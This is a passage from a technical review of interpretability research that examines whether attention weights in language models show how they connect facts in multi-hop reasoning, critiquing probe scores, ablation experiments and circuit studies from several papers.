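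The model may also have found a shortcut. *MechanisticProbe* (2023), the code that Hou and colleagues released, leaves out questions that have no proof or whose proof relies on failing to derive something. Each remaining false statement, such as "Erin is not rough", is therefore one whose opposite follows from the context. A fine-tuned model might learn to rely partly on the word "not".

On ProofWriter, the ordering score doesn't necessarily measure order, even though it looks much better. In the example, distinguishing height 0 from height 1 means distinguishing a fact from a rule, and rules have a distinctive wording. The code also lists all the facts before all the rules when it measures attention. A trained model may attend differently to facts and rules whether or not it applies the rules to the facts.

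In the simplest case, with two statements in the context, the classifier could assign the heights perfectly from the untrained model's attention. The correction then gives zero divided by zero, although the paper lists the trained models' scores as 100. With four or more statements, the untrained model did little better than chance, so position alone does not explain the scores in those cases. The effect of wording could be tested by having the classifier separate useless facts from useless rules. If it did so just as well, the ordering score would not be evidence of reasoning. Hou and colleagues do not report such a test.

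### ARC's irrelevant statements

The pattern is reversed on ARC. For questions with a tree of depth one, LLaMA's selection score was 97.5, but its accuracy was 56.3%. For depth two, the figures were 96.5 and 55.4%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The ordering scores for the two depths were 61.7 and 53.4. If the selection scores are taken at face value, LLaMA found the useful statements almost every time but still got nearly half of the questions wrong.

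The paper does not describe how it chose ARC's useless statements. The annotated trees come from *STREET* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which supplies each ARC question with only the premises it needs. In one example, the question is which event happens on a daily cycle, and the premises are that the sun rises and sets once a day and that rising and setting are both events. The tree combines these premises into a written conclusion, from which the answer follows.

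The released code treats every unit of this text except the final answer line as a statement. It counts the three premises and the written conclusion as useful, and the question and its four answer options as useless. It then repeats the question and options after the statements and measures attention from this repeated text.

If the processed data match the code, the useless statements are exact copies of text in the question. Attention heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token would make these statements easy to recognise. The classifier can use a difference in attention in either direction, so the useless statements might even receive more attention than the useful ones. A score of 97.5 on this task is no evidence that LLaMA can tell relevant scientific facts from irrelevant ones.

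The ordering score on ARC has a similar weakness. The written conclusion comes after the options and is the last statement before the question appears again, so the classifier may partly be separating late text from early text.

### Correlations with accuracy

To relate the scores to correct answers, Hou and colleagues drew 2,048 random batches of 64 to 128 ProofWriter questions. For each batch, they measured 4-shot LLaMA's accuracy and calculated both scores. Across the batches, accuracy had a correlation of 0.27 with the selection score and 0.71 with the ordering score, which means it shared about 8% of its variation with the first and 51% with the second. The two scores were practically uncorrelated with each other.

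This result supports the idea that ordering matters more than selection, but it only compares batches of questions. The classifier needs many statements to compare, so it can't score a single question, and the correlation can't show that the order is clearer when a particular answer is right. The released code also measures accuracy and attention in separate runs, with different worked examples in the prompt. The scores therefore reflect properties of the questions in a batch rather than what happened while the model answered them.

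Difficulty could also explain the correlation between accuracy and the ordering score. The code doesn't hold the number of statements constant, and both measures are lower for longer contexts. But the selection score falls even more steeply with length. If length explained most of the correlation, the selection and ordering scores should rise and fall together from batch to batch, and they don't. Other differences between questions, such as wording, could still affect both accuracy and the ordering score.

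Hou and colleagues also tested whether a high ordering score is associated with robustness. They negated one useless statement per question, which should leave the answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10% in batches with an ordering score below 0.7 and rose by around 4% in batches with high scores. However, the released code always negates the first statement, even when the answer depends on it, because it searches for the statement's text in a proof that contains only labels and never finds a match. If the published results come from this version, some answers counted as errors may be correct given the changed premise.

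### Layer by layer

Hou and colleagues repeated the classification using only the attention up to a given layer. LLaMA's selection score levelled off by layer 2 on both datasets, while its ordering score kept rising until the middle layers. On ProofWriter, the classifier could identify statements at height 0 from the attention in layer 2, but those at height 1 only in later layers. Hou and colleagues interpret this as the model first finding the relevant facts and then working out the next step.

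A plateau in layer 2 means only that later layers don't improve the classifier's score. With 16 statements, the score levels off at a low value, so most of the selection remains unexplained. Word matching could produce such an early signal, because the question shares the name "Erin" with "Erin is cold" and the word "rough" with the rule.

The order is clearer in GPT-2's number task. When the question asks for the fourth-smallest number, the useful statements are the four smallest numbers, and the fourth is at the top of the tree. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 got none of these questions right, and its selection and ordering scores were low. After separate fine-tuning for each *k* from 1 to 8, its accuracy was between 91% and nearly 100%, with selection scores of 77 to 94 and ordering scores of 88 to 98. Attention in the lower layers went to the *k* smallest numbers. The *k*-th stood out only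 in layers near the top, and the ordering score was not high until layer 10 of 12.

With lists of 64 numbers and *k* up to 32, accuracy fell from near 100% to about 15%. The selection score stayed above 30, but the ordering score dropped to zero at a *k* of around 20, so ordering seems to fail before selection. In this task, though, the number at the top of the tree is also the answer, so the late rise in the ordering score may only show that the model is copying the answer, not performing a separate reasoning step.

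### Removing heads from GPT-2

Hou and colleagues used the number task to check whether the classifier was finding structure that the model never uses. For each of GPT-2's 144 heads, they measured how concentrated its average attention was on numbers of a particular rank, such as the smallest, and on particular positions in the list. They then switched off heads in order of concentration.

Switching off the 10% of attention heads most focused on rank sharply reduced accuracy, while switching off the 40% most focused on position made little difference. When the task was to find the smallest number, GPT-2 remained accurate even with 90% of its heads switched off, starting with those most focused on position. Hou and colleagues conclude that the attention their probe detects has a causal effect on the answer.

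The experiment shows that GPT-2 needs heads that respond to the size of numbers, which is unsurprising in a task about size. It doesn't test the order of the steps, because the removed heads could serve either step. A test of the order would disable the early heads that attend to all *k* numbers and check whether the later heads can still find the *k*-th. There is no equivalent experiment for LLaMA, so on ProofWriter and ARC the link between the scores and the answers is only a correlation.

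### Longer chains and later probes

The ProofWriter results only cover trees of depth one at most, which leaves out about 30% of the data, because longer chains allow more than one order. Suppose there is a second rule, "If someone is rough then they are white", and the question is whether Erin is white. A model can infer that Erin is rough and then that she is white. It can also combine the two rules into "If someone is cold then they are white" and then apply that to Erin. Both are connected reasoning, but a probe based on the annotated order would count the second as a mistake.

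Later work suggests that models do take steps in unexpected orders. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) follows the strongest attention links back from the last token in models that predict a changing state. In some of these models, the links form a rough tree, with each layer's links spanning a wider stretch of text. The tree has redundant and crossing branches, which may come from several overlapping trees. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), a small transformer has to name the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. Attention at the last token of the prompt traces the path layer by layer, before the model has written any of it.

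*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) studies more complex reasoning by probing hidden states, not attention, for how deep each statement is in a graph, how far apart two statements are, and whether they are directly connected.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the heads is another limit. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) shows different patterns that an average can hide in Qwen3-8B's attention on a ProofWriter example. In some heads a token attends almost entirely to itself, in others a series of tokens attend to one earlier token, and in a third group the attention follows a copied phrase.

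Two studies from 2026 give causal evidence from newer models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* finds distinct phases of reasoning and specialised heads in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. It covers only problems the models solved, about 75% of them for Qwen3 and 35% to 40% for the other two, so it cannot show whether the phases break down when a model answers incorrectly.

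*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) scores attention heads by their effect on the model's output. The heads that match a rule's conditions to the facts come first and are mostly in the middle layers. A small number of heads account for most of the effect on choosing a rule. The first causally important step is therefore later than the layer-2 plateau in LLaMA, though the models and tasks differ. The model is also prompted to give the premises before the rule, so the order of the stages may come partly from the prompt.

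## Whether the answer depends on what is attended

If an answer depends on a model's attention to a supporting fact, changing that attention or removing the fact should change the answer. Researchers test this by replacing attention weights, deleting passages or switching off heads, and then checking what the model answers.

### Different weights, same answer

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, applied such tests to several language tasks, including the first three bAbI tasks. Their main model was a recurrent network that read a text word by word in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention step then gave each word a weight, and the model answered from the weighted sum of the vectors.

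They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which estimates how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly. The other was the change in the output when they deleted the word. The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ), which is 1 if two measures rank all the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

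| bAbI task | Accuracy | Attention and gradients | Attention and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one supporting fact | 100% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 2, two supporting facts | 65% | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 3, three supporting facts | 64% | 0.24 | 0.26 |

By this measure, the attention weights on task 2 did not indicate which words the answer depended on. But the measure counts every word equally, and the task's stories average 67 words, most of them irrelevant. A model could put 0.9 of its weight on the right word and still get a correlation near zero if it ranked the other 66 arbitrarily. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem, but point out that gradients and deletion correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average across their datasets. Noise from irrelevant words should have lowered the correlation between gradients and deletion too.

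In the recurrent network, as in a transformer, each word's vector also contains information about other words. This mixing seems to partly explain the lower correlation between attention and gradients in that network. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler model that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to between 0.61 and 0.72 on the three tasks, although that model answered far fewer questions correctly.

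Next, they changed the attention weights and left everything else in the model fixed. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the output, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but barely changed the output. For question answering, the limit was a total variation distance of 0.05, meaning that at most 5% of the probability moved between answers. They found such weights for many examples in every dataset.

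One of their bAbI examples asks where Sandra is, in a story where first John and then Sandra travelled to the garden. The alternative weights changed the output by only 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, observe that in the printed question-answering examples the alternative weights fall on another occurrence of the right word, which here would be "garden" in the sentence about John. The model can therefore answer correctly while attending to a distractor, but only because the distractor contains the same word.

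### Learned weights still carry information

Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly object that a trained model's attention weights depend on its other parts, because the model computes them from the same vectors that the weights then combine. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each example, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. The original weights can also be one explanation of an output even when other weights give the same output.

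Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own tests on six of the classification tasks, but not on bAbI or any other question answering task. They first forced the model to weight all words equally. On two sets of news articles, this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so the model hardly needed learned attention weights there, and changing them could not reveal much. On detecting diabetes from hospital notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

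They then trained models to match the original model's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. This worked, though the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's example-by-example search. On film reviews from IMDb, one such model had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. The distance between the two models' attention weights averaged 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

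Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the two sets of attention weights were equally informative by giving them to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation and can't set its own attention weights. The table gives the simpler model's F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | IMDb reviews | Short film reviews | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.873 |
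| Original model | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.931 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.932 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks. The alternative weights were much less useful on three, even though they had worked well in the model that produced them. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter, but a model can reach the same predictions with very different attention. For multi-hop questions, high attention to a supporting fact is a reason to suspect that the answer depends on it, but this still needs testing.

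### Models with many layers and heads

Neither paper tested transformers, but part of the argument applies to them as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a head reads 3,000 tokens and each value vector has 128 components. To keep the head's output the same, the attention weights must satisfy 128 equations, plus one more to keep their sum at 1. That leaves at least 3,000 − 129 = 2,871 independent ways to change the weights slightly without changing the output. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions one correction that removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, and another that accounts for the lengths of the vectors.

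Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too. A transformer head computes its weights from queries and keys, so it may be unable to produce most of these alternative weights. And in a deep model, one can't change the weights in an early layer and hold everything else fixed, because the queries, keys and values in later layers depend on that layer's output.

Attention can still help predict what an intervention will do. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith (2019) removed words and measured how many removals it took to change the model's decision. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient predicted the important words better than the weight alone. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that removes sources and learns from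 the effects how much each head's attention should count. It predicts the effect of removing a source about as well as much slower methods do.

### Removing passages from the context

*Retrieval from Within* (Hoffer, Blau et al., 2026) compared an attention-based score for each passage with how much removing that passage worsened the results. Its system, INTRA, has an encoder that reads the passages and a decoder that writes the answer. The decoder runs once to score the passages and again to answer from the selected ones. To score a passage, INTRA finds the best match among the passage's tokens for each of the decoder's query vectors, using the same dot product as attention, and adds up these matches.

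The score is therefore not an attention weight taken while the model answers. There is no softmax, so passages don't compete for a fixed total. Hoffer and colleagues also trained the scoring on labels for supporting passages, leaving the rest of the model unchanged during that step.

The decoder received 20 passages for each of 7,384 HotpotQA questions, and passages were removed one at a time, for a total of 147,680 removals. The effect was measured as the fall in exact-match accuracy and in the log probability of the right answer. Log probability is given in nats, and a loss of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

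| Rank by INTRA's score | Share that are supporting passages | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 7.2 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 40% | 5.7 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.3 | 0.41 |
| 4–5 | 8% | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 6–10 | 3% | −0.5 | 0.07 |
| 11–20 | 1% | −0.1 | 0.04 |

Removing highly ranked passages does more damage, but the share of supporting passages falls just as steeply down the ranking. The greater damage could therefore come from losing supporting passages, rather than from the answer depending on what scores highly. Separating these explanations requires comparing supporting passages with each other.

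Among supporting passages, the average effect of removal rose from 2.06 nats at rank 1 to 3.54 nats at ranks 11 to 20. This is the opposite of what Hoffer and colleagues conclude from these averages, which is that the decoder relies less on the supporting passages that INTRA ranks lower. The averages are also consistent with the table. At rank 1, 72% of passages are supporting, and 72% of 2.06 is 1.48, close to the overall 1.43. At ranks 11 to 20, only 1% are supporting, and 1% of 3.54 is about 0.04. The overall decline thus comes from the falling share of supporting passages. Few supporting passages rank below tenth, so the 3.54 is based on a much smaller group, but nothing in these averages suggests that a higher score means more dependence among supporting passages.

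A direct comparison confirms this. When both supporting passages were retrieved, the answer depended more on the higher-scoring one in only 47.3% of cases (95% interval 46.0% to 48.6%). Hoffer and colleagues call this no better than chance, but the whole interval is below 50%, so it was slightly worse.

On 5,288 questions where exactly one supporting passage contains the answer, removing that passage lowered the answer's log-probability by 6.05 nats, which divides its probability by about 420. Removing the other supporting passage, the bridge, lowered the log-probability by only 0.16 nats, which reduces the probability by about 15%. Yet INTRA put the bridge passage in its top five more often (78.3% of the time) than the passage with the answer (66.1%).

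The small average drop from removing the bridge, 0.16 nats, fits Min and colleagues' finding that a reader can often answer HotpotQA questions from one paragraph. But some questions may still need the bridge. The average would be the same if one question in ten lost 1.6 nats without it and the others lost nothing.

### Groups of layers and single heads

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) tested whether attention predicts the effect of interventions inside a model. Laya, a model with 421 million parameters, reads a text and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a request. This task isn't multi-hop question answering. Each option has a name and a description, and the model scores the option at a marker token placed before it.

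To test whether Laya follows an option's name or its description, Khan and colleagues moved each name to another option's description. The correct option was still the one with the right description, but a version of Laya that they had trained further picked the one with the right name on 66.9% of the 320 questions they used for interventions.

They then blocked attention from each marker to its option's name in all heads of four consecutive layers at a time. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 (of 28, counting from 0) reduced the rate to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%. Across 13 such groups of layers, the average attention to the name had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it.

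For single heads, the correlation disappeared. Khan and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 448 heads by its average and measured how far this reduced the lead of the option with the right name. A head's attention to the name had a correlation of 0.01 with this effect. Three of their heads illustrate why:

| Head | Attention to the option's name | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 1 | 74.8%, the highest of all | Not among the 20 largest |
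| Layer 16, head 3 | 71.8% | 3.81 logits, the largest |
| Layer 15, head 4 | 0.0% | 3.70 logits, the second largest |

The head in layer 15 may pass on information that other heads collected earlier, or influence the choice in some other way. Of the 20 heads with the largest effects, 16 put less than 3% of their attention on the name.

The contrast between layers and heads is less clear than the two correlations make it seem. Blocking attention to the name removes one route for information through a head, while ablation removes everything the head does. The outcomes also differ, since the first correlation concerns how often the model follows the name and the second concerns a difference in logits. Neighbouring groups of layers overlap by two layers, so there are fewer than 13 independent observations. Khan and colleagues call the correlation of 0.73 suggestive.

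If the pattern holds for multi-hop questions, scores averaged over a layer, like the IC score, could help find the layers where the model reads a document, but they would not identify the heads that affect the answer. A picture of one head with most of its weight on a supporting fact would then be poor evidence that the answer depends on that head.

### Heads that find the answer in a passage

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) first selected heads by their effect on the answer, then examined their attention. They were looking for a circuit, the small set of components a model relies on for a task. The task was to copy an answer from a passage, and the models included Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.

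They started from 1,000 factual questions, each with a passage written by a language model. In one version they changed the answer in the passage, for example so that the Space Needle was in New York instead of Seattle. A model that answered "New York" must have taken this from the passage. They then identified the important components as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and changed passage, and again on a corrupted question and passage about something else.
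2. Copy the output of one component from the corrupted run into the first run. Keep the other components as they were, so that only the direct effect on the output remains.
3. Measure how improbable the answer becomes.
4. Rank the components by this effect, and add them to the circuit one by one until replacing them together makes the answer sufficiently improbable.

Basu and colleagues found that a circuit of about ten attention heads was enough for answering from the passage. Switching off the direct connections from this circuit also lowered accuracy on HotpotQA more than switching off those from a random circuit. In each model, one head in the circuit attended mainly to the answer in the passage. They used this head to cite sources by taking the text it attended to most for each token of the answer.

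They tested these citations on HotpotQA questions, with the following F1 by number of hops:

| Hops | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Quality drops after one hop, stays about level up to four, and drops again at five. Basu and colleagues warn that the groups are very uneven in size, and they don't explain how they counted hops. HotpotQA questions normally use two paragraphs, so the hop counts may refer to supporting sentences.

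Some decline would occur even with a perfect head. The method selects one stretch of text per answer token, so a one-token answer yields one citation. If that citation is one of five supporting sentences, precision is 1 and recall is 0.2, for an F1 of 0.33. The lower scores therefore don't show that the models failed to use the other facts. Basu and colleagues chose the heads using single-fact questions and each head's direct effect on the output. This approach would tend to miss heads that find a bridge entity for later layers to use.

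Their most useful result for interpreting attention comes from answers that the model gave from memory. They replaced the answer in the passage with a dash, so that the Space Needle was in "–", and the model still answered "Seattle". The head that had pointed to the answer now attended strongly to the dash, where the answer had been, even though the model's answer came from parametric knowledge.

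Basu and colleagues multiplied the highest attention score on the passage by 10 in three layers, before the softmax. The models then answered from the passage in 92% of the cases where they originally hadn't, so attention to the passage can control the answer when it is strengthened.

### What an intervention can prove

| Intervention | What a changed answer supports | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
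| Replacing attention weights | The output depends on those weights | The model might never produce the replacements |
| Removing a passage | The model used something in it | Memory or another passage may supply the same fact |
| Blocking attention between tokens | Information travelled between them in those layers | The blocked weight moves to other tokens |
| Ablating a head | The head contributes to the answer in some way | Other heads may take over, and the head may have several functions |

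When the answer stays the same, the conclusion is weaker still, because the model may have a backup. Khan and colleagues' results contain a striking case. On their full set of 951 questions with the original names, either the names or the descriptions were nearly sufficient alone:

| Change to the model or its input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.4% |
| Descriptions deleted | 83.8% |
| Attention from markers to names blocked in all layers | 86.3% |
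| Both | 12.7% |

Someone who tried only one change at a time could conclude that the model needed neither. Heads can be redundant in the same way. If one head brings "Andrew Wood" from one paragraph and another brings it from the other, switching off either may leave the answer "Malfunkshun" unchanged. Ablating heads in groups helps reveal this, but ablating larger groups also does more unrelated damage. When Khan and colleagues ablated the 80 heads with the largest effects, accuracy with the original names fell from 90.3% to 41.9%.

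Another problem is that the interventions create internal states that the model never encountered in training, as Khan and colleagues note, and its behaviour in those states may be poor evidence of how it normally works. The 12.7% illustrates this, because random guessing would give roughly 25%, so the model did worse than if it merely lacked the information. Replacing a head's output with its average keeps it closer to its usual values than setting it to zero, although the two methods gave similar results in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

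Blocking attention to a supporting fact also increases attention to the other tokens. If a head puts 0.75 of its weight on the fact, blocking it makes the softmax multiply every other weight by four. The answer may change because the fact is missing or because the head now brings in four times as much from the other tokens. Blocking attention to other tokens in the same layers, as Khan and colleagues did, is a useful control, especially if those tokens had a similar share of the weight. The same difficulties affect experiments that disable heads thought to locate a bridge entity, or heads that are active while a model writes out its reasoning.

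Even a clean removal test can't show that a model connected two facts. In the comparison of Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, removing either article should hurt the model's performance, even if it looks up the two numbers separately.

Changing a fact is more informative than removing it. Suppose the context for the Cold War question says that India became independent in 1947 and Libya in 1951. If a researcher changes the start of the Cold War from 1947 to 1951, a model that uses the year to choose the country should switch from India to Libya. A disconnected reader has no reason to switch. (Invented events would keep memory of the real date from interfering.)

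A switch to Libya would be good evidence that the model connected the facts, but it wouldn't show that the model did so by attending to the supporting facts when it produced the answer. To show how the model made the connection, a researcher would have to find where it carries the year from one sentence to the other, or to the question, and block that route. The answer should then stop changing with the year, while the model should still be able to read both sentences.

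## How attention carries the bridge entity between facts

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer small enough to analyze how attention connects two facts. It has three layers with one attention head per layer. Its input is ten pairs of entities, which form five two-hop chains, followed by a query. If one chain is A → B and B → C and the query is A, the correct answer is C, and B is the bridge entity.

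The order of the chains changes between inputs, and their pairs can interleave, but a chain's first pair always comes before its second. The labels also change with every input, so the model can't answer from parametric knowledge. Each entity is a single token. Guo and colleagues call the first entity in a pair the parent and the second the child, so the ten children are the five bridges and the five ends. Only one of the ends is the answer.

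Bypassing the small networks that follow the attention steps hardly changed the model's accuracy, so the model must rely almost entirely on attention. The attention weights show that it uses two quite different methods at different stages of training.

### Guessing and connecting

After about 400 training steps, the model had learned to pick one of the five ends at random. It did this as follows:

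1. In layer 2, each child attends equally to all the parents before it and copies a mixture of them.
2. In layer 3, the query attends equally to all ten children and combines what they contain.

In layer 3, each child's contribution raises its own logit and lowers the logits of the parents it has copied. B is the child in A → B, which raises its logit, but it is also the parent in B → C, so later children lower it again. C is never a parent, so nothing lowers its logit. At step 400, an end token's value vector added 7.14 to its own logit and subtracted 1.55 from the logits of the bridges before it. It had almost no effect on the bridges after it, so the model was using information from the input rather than memorised facts about the labels.

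The model could tell ends from bridges, but it didn't use the query to choose among the ends. Two of the ten children belong to the right chain, which therefore got 20% of the query's attention in layer 3, and the model was right about one time in five. The right chain's share of attention was the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

This method would look much better in a context with fewer chains. With two, the right chain would get 50% of the attention and the model would be right half the time. With one, both figures would be 100%. A researcher who mixed such contexts would find that attention to the supporting facts correlates with correct answers, even though the model never connects two facts.

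Around step 800, accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. The model had learned a method that Guo and colleagues call the sequential query:

1. In layer 1, each child attends to its own parent, the token just before it, and copies it. The B in A → B now also contains A, and C also contains B.
2. In layer 2, the query A attends to the child that contains A, which is B, and copies B.
3. In layer 3, the query uses its copy of B to find the child that contains B. That child is C, the answer.

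This is connected reasoning, because the search in layer 3 depends on the result from layer 2. A token's vector can hold two entities at once because the copied entity occupies different directions from the token's own identity. Guo and colleagues checked this by comparing the model's value vectors with its token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The two were less similar than random vectors of the same length.

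The paper is inconsistent about when the copying in layer 1 began. The main text includes it in both methods, but the appendix describes the layer's attention at step 400 as spread evenly over all earlier tokens. Guessing doesn't need these copies, so they may have developed only with the sequential query.

There is another way to connect the facts, which Sanford and colleagues (2024) had worked out in theory. In this "double induction head", C looks back in layer 2 for the earlier occurrence of its parent, B, and copies A from it. In layer 3, the query A only has to find the end that contains A. Guo and colleagues did not see their model learn this method, but it is a useful comparison:

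| Method | What the query needs from layer 2 | Query's attention in layer 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Nothing | All ten children equally | About 20% |
| Sequential query | B, from the first fact | C | Nearly 100% |
| Double induction head | Nothing | C | 100% in theory |

The sequential query and the double induction head have the same attention pattern in layer 3, where the query attends to the second fact but not the first, even though both mechanisms need the first fact. With a double induction head, the query never has to attend to the first fact, because the two facts are connected before the query comes in. A score based on the final tokens could then give the first fact zero, however much the answer depends on it.

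A double induction head also requires the second fact to come after the first, because a causal mask stops C from attending to anything later. The sequential query works with the facts in either order, since the query comes after both. HotpotQA's example presents the two Mother Love Bone paragraphs with the end of the chain first, so a causal model would need something like the sequential query to link them.

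The sequential query and double induction heads both need three layers for two hops. For longer chains, the sequential query needs one layer per hop plus one for copying, while the number of layers needed for double induction heads grows only logarithmically with the number of hops.

### Why accuracy jumps

To explain the sudden improvement, Guo and colleagues simulated the sequential query with only three parameters. These control how strongly a child attends to its parent (α), the query to the bridge (β) and the query to the end (γ). Substituting their equations into one another gives the three attention weights:

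$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N)$$

$$S(u, M) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M}$$

*S* is a simplified softmax in which one token has score *u* and *M* competing tokens have score zero. *N* depends on the input length.

The score for finding the end is γ multiplied by the weights from both earlier steps. With a γ of 8, the score is only 0.02 if both weights are 0.05, but about 6.5 if both are 0.9. Improving any one step therefore helps training little while the others are weak, but once all three begin to work, they reinforce each other.

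In the simulation, the error stayed level for about 1,000 steps and then dropped sharply as all three parameters rose together. The simulation lacked both the guessing method and the gradual early improvement seen in the real transformer. Guo and colleagues conclude that learning to guess caused the early improvement and learning the sequential query caused the sharp drop.

The simulation does show that the sequential query alone can produce a jump. The conclusion about guessing is less secure, because they left guessing out of a simplified model rather than preventing it in the transformer. (The two also used different training algorithms, so their step counts aren't comparable.)

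### Distracting chains in Llama2-7B

Guo and colleagues then looked for the same two stages in Llama2-7B, a language model from 2023. They wrote short texts from six templates about family relations, geography, biology and time zones. In one template, a species belongs to a genus and the genus belongs to a family, and the model has to name the species' family. They used invented names for places and biological groups to limit the influence of real-world knowledge.

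Llama2-7B could answer correctly when the text contained a single chain. Adding one distracting chain halved the probability of the right answer on every topic. With more distracting chains, the right answer was about as probable as each wrong one, as it would be if the model were guessing.

They next fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain. The right answer still had a high probability with up to five chains in the text, although training had never included more than two. A model that had only learned to handle two chains should have done worse with five, so the result is good evidence that the fine-tuned model used the query to pick the right chain.

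Guo and colleagues inferred the sequential query from Llama2-7B's answers and did not trace its attention, so their result is not evidence of how the model ignored extra chains. A double induction head could ignore them just as well. They also list only one set of templates, so the fine-tuning and test prompts probably used the same wording.

The initial failure also varies by model. With one distracting chain, Guo and colleagues got similar results from Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B, but with more chains the correct end entity did better in Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and worse in OLMo-7B. These models are all old by now, and the three models from 2026 that Tao and colleagues tested answered most of their rebuilt questions correctly despite complete competing paths.

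### Heads that link a description to an entity

Liu and colleagues found attention heads in Qwen3-4B that do something similar to layer 2 of the sequential query. One of their examples asks, "Where did the author of Princeps Pastorum die?" *Princeps Pastorum* is an encyclical by Pope John XXIII. When the model reads a passage about the encyclical and then the question, these heads carry information from the mention of John XXIII to the words "the author of Princeps Pastorum" before the model writes anything. Its later layers could then use those words to look up where he died, much as if the question had named him.

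Liu and colleagues call these addressing heads. They selected eight of the model's 1,152 heads by output share, the part of a head's output that comes from an entity's mentions. On 400 new questions generated the same way as the selection questions, the eight heads ranked the right entity first 59.0% of the time. Comparing the texts by embedding similarity did so 37.0% of the time at best.

To test whether the model needs these heads to answer, Liu and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages. They used 304 two-hop MuSiQue questions, each with the two gold passages and four distractors. The question described the bridge entity without naming it in one condition, and named it in the other. The table gives the model's accuracy and, for random heads, the range of changes over three draws.

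| Ablated heads | Bridge described | Bridge named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 62.5% |
| The eight addressing heads | 19.7% | 53.6% |
| Eight random heads from layers 18 to 22 | −4.0 to −2.0 points | −3.0 to −1.3 points |
| Eight random heads from any layer | −1.0 to +0.7 points | −1.3 to +1.0 points |

Without the addressing heads, the model lost about half of its correct answers (20.4 percentage points) when the question described the bridge, but a seventh (8.9 points) when the question named it. The difference of 11.5 points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 19.1. The heads therefore matter more when the model has to work out who or what the bridge is, though how much more is quite uncertain.

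The greater difficulty of questions with a described bridge probably doesn't explain why ablating the addressing heads hurts performance more on them. Ablating eight random heads from the same layers reduced performance only slightly more with a described bridge than with a named one. Ablating the addressing heads also lowered performance by 8.9 points with a named bridge, which shows that they have other uses, such as helping the model interpret the rest of the question.

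The location of the effect is better evidence that the heads link the description to the entity. When Liu and colleagues ablated the heads only at the words that describe the bridge entity, accuracy fell by 13.2 points, almost two thirds of the full effect. Ablating them at the same number of other tokens lowered it by 3.0 points. In each case, the model could still read both gold passages.

The heads also respond to what the passage says, not just to famous names. Liu and colleagues made 300 questions whose passage also mentions a second entity of the same type, such as another person. An invented name ranked first 25% of the time when they edited the passage so that the description applied to it, but only 3% of the time when they gave it to the other entity. The 25% rate is not high, and without the result for the unedited passages, it's impossible to say how much the unfamiliar name lowered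 it.

These experiments examine how the model identifies the bridge entity, but not how it then uses the bridge to find the next fact. The model still answered 19.7% of questions without the addressing heads, possibly by using other heads that do the same job or shortcuts that don't need the bridge.

### What the last word misses

Reading attention only at the last word of the question would miss much of this. Liu and colleagues put the gold passages of longer MuSiQue questions among ten passages and ranked the entities that the question did not name. The table gives the share of questions whose bridge entities ranked in the top five, first by the highest score at any word of the question and then by the score at the last token only.

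| Bridges in the top five | Every word | Last token only |
|---|---|---|
| Second bridge of three-hop questions | 85.3% | 52.3% |
| Third bridge of four-hop questions | 85.0% | 36.2% |
| All bridges of three-hop questions | 79.8% | 42.3% |
| All bridges of four-hop questions | 75.6% | 16.5% |

For the first bridge, using only the last token cost much less, 9.7 points on three-hop questions and 11.8 on four-hop ones.

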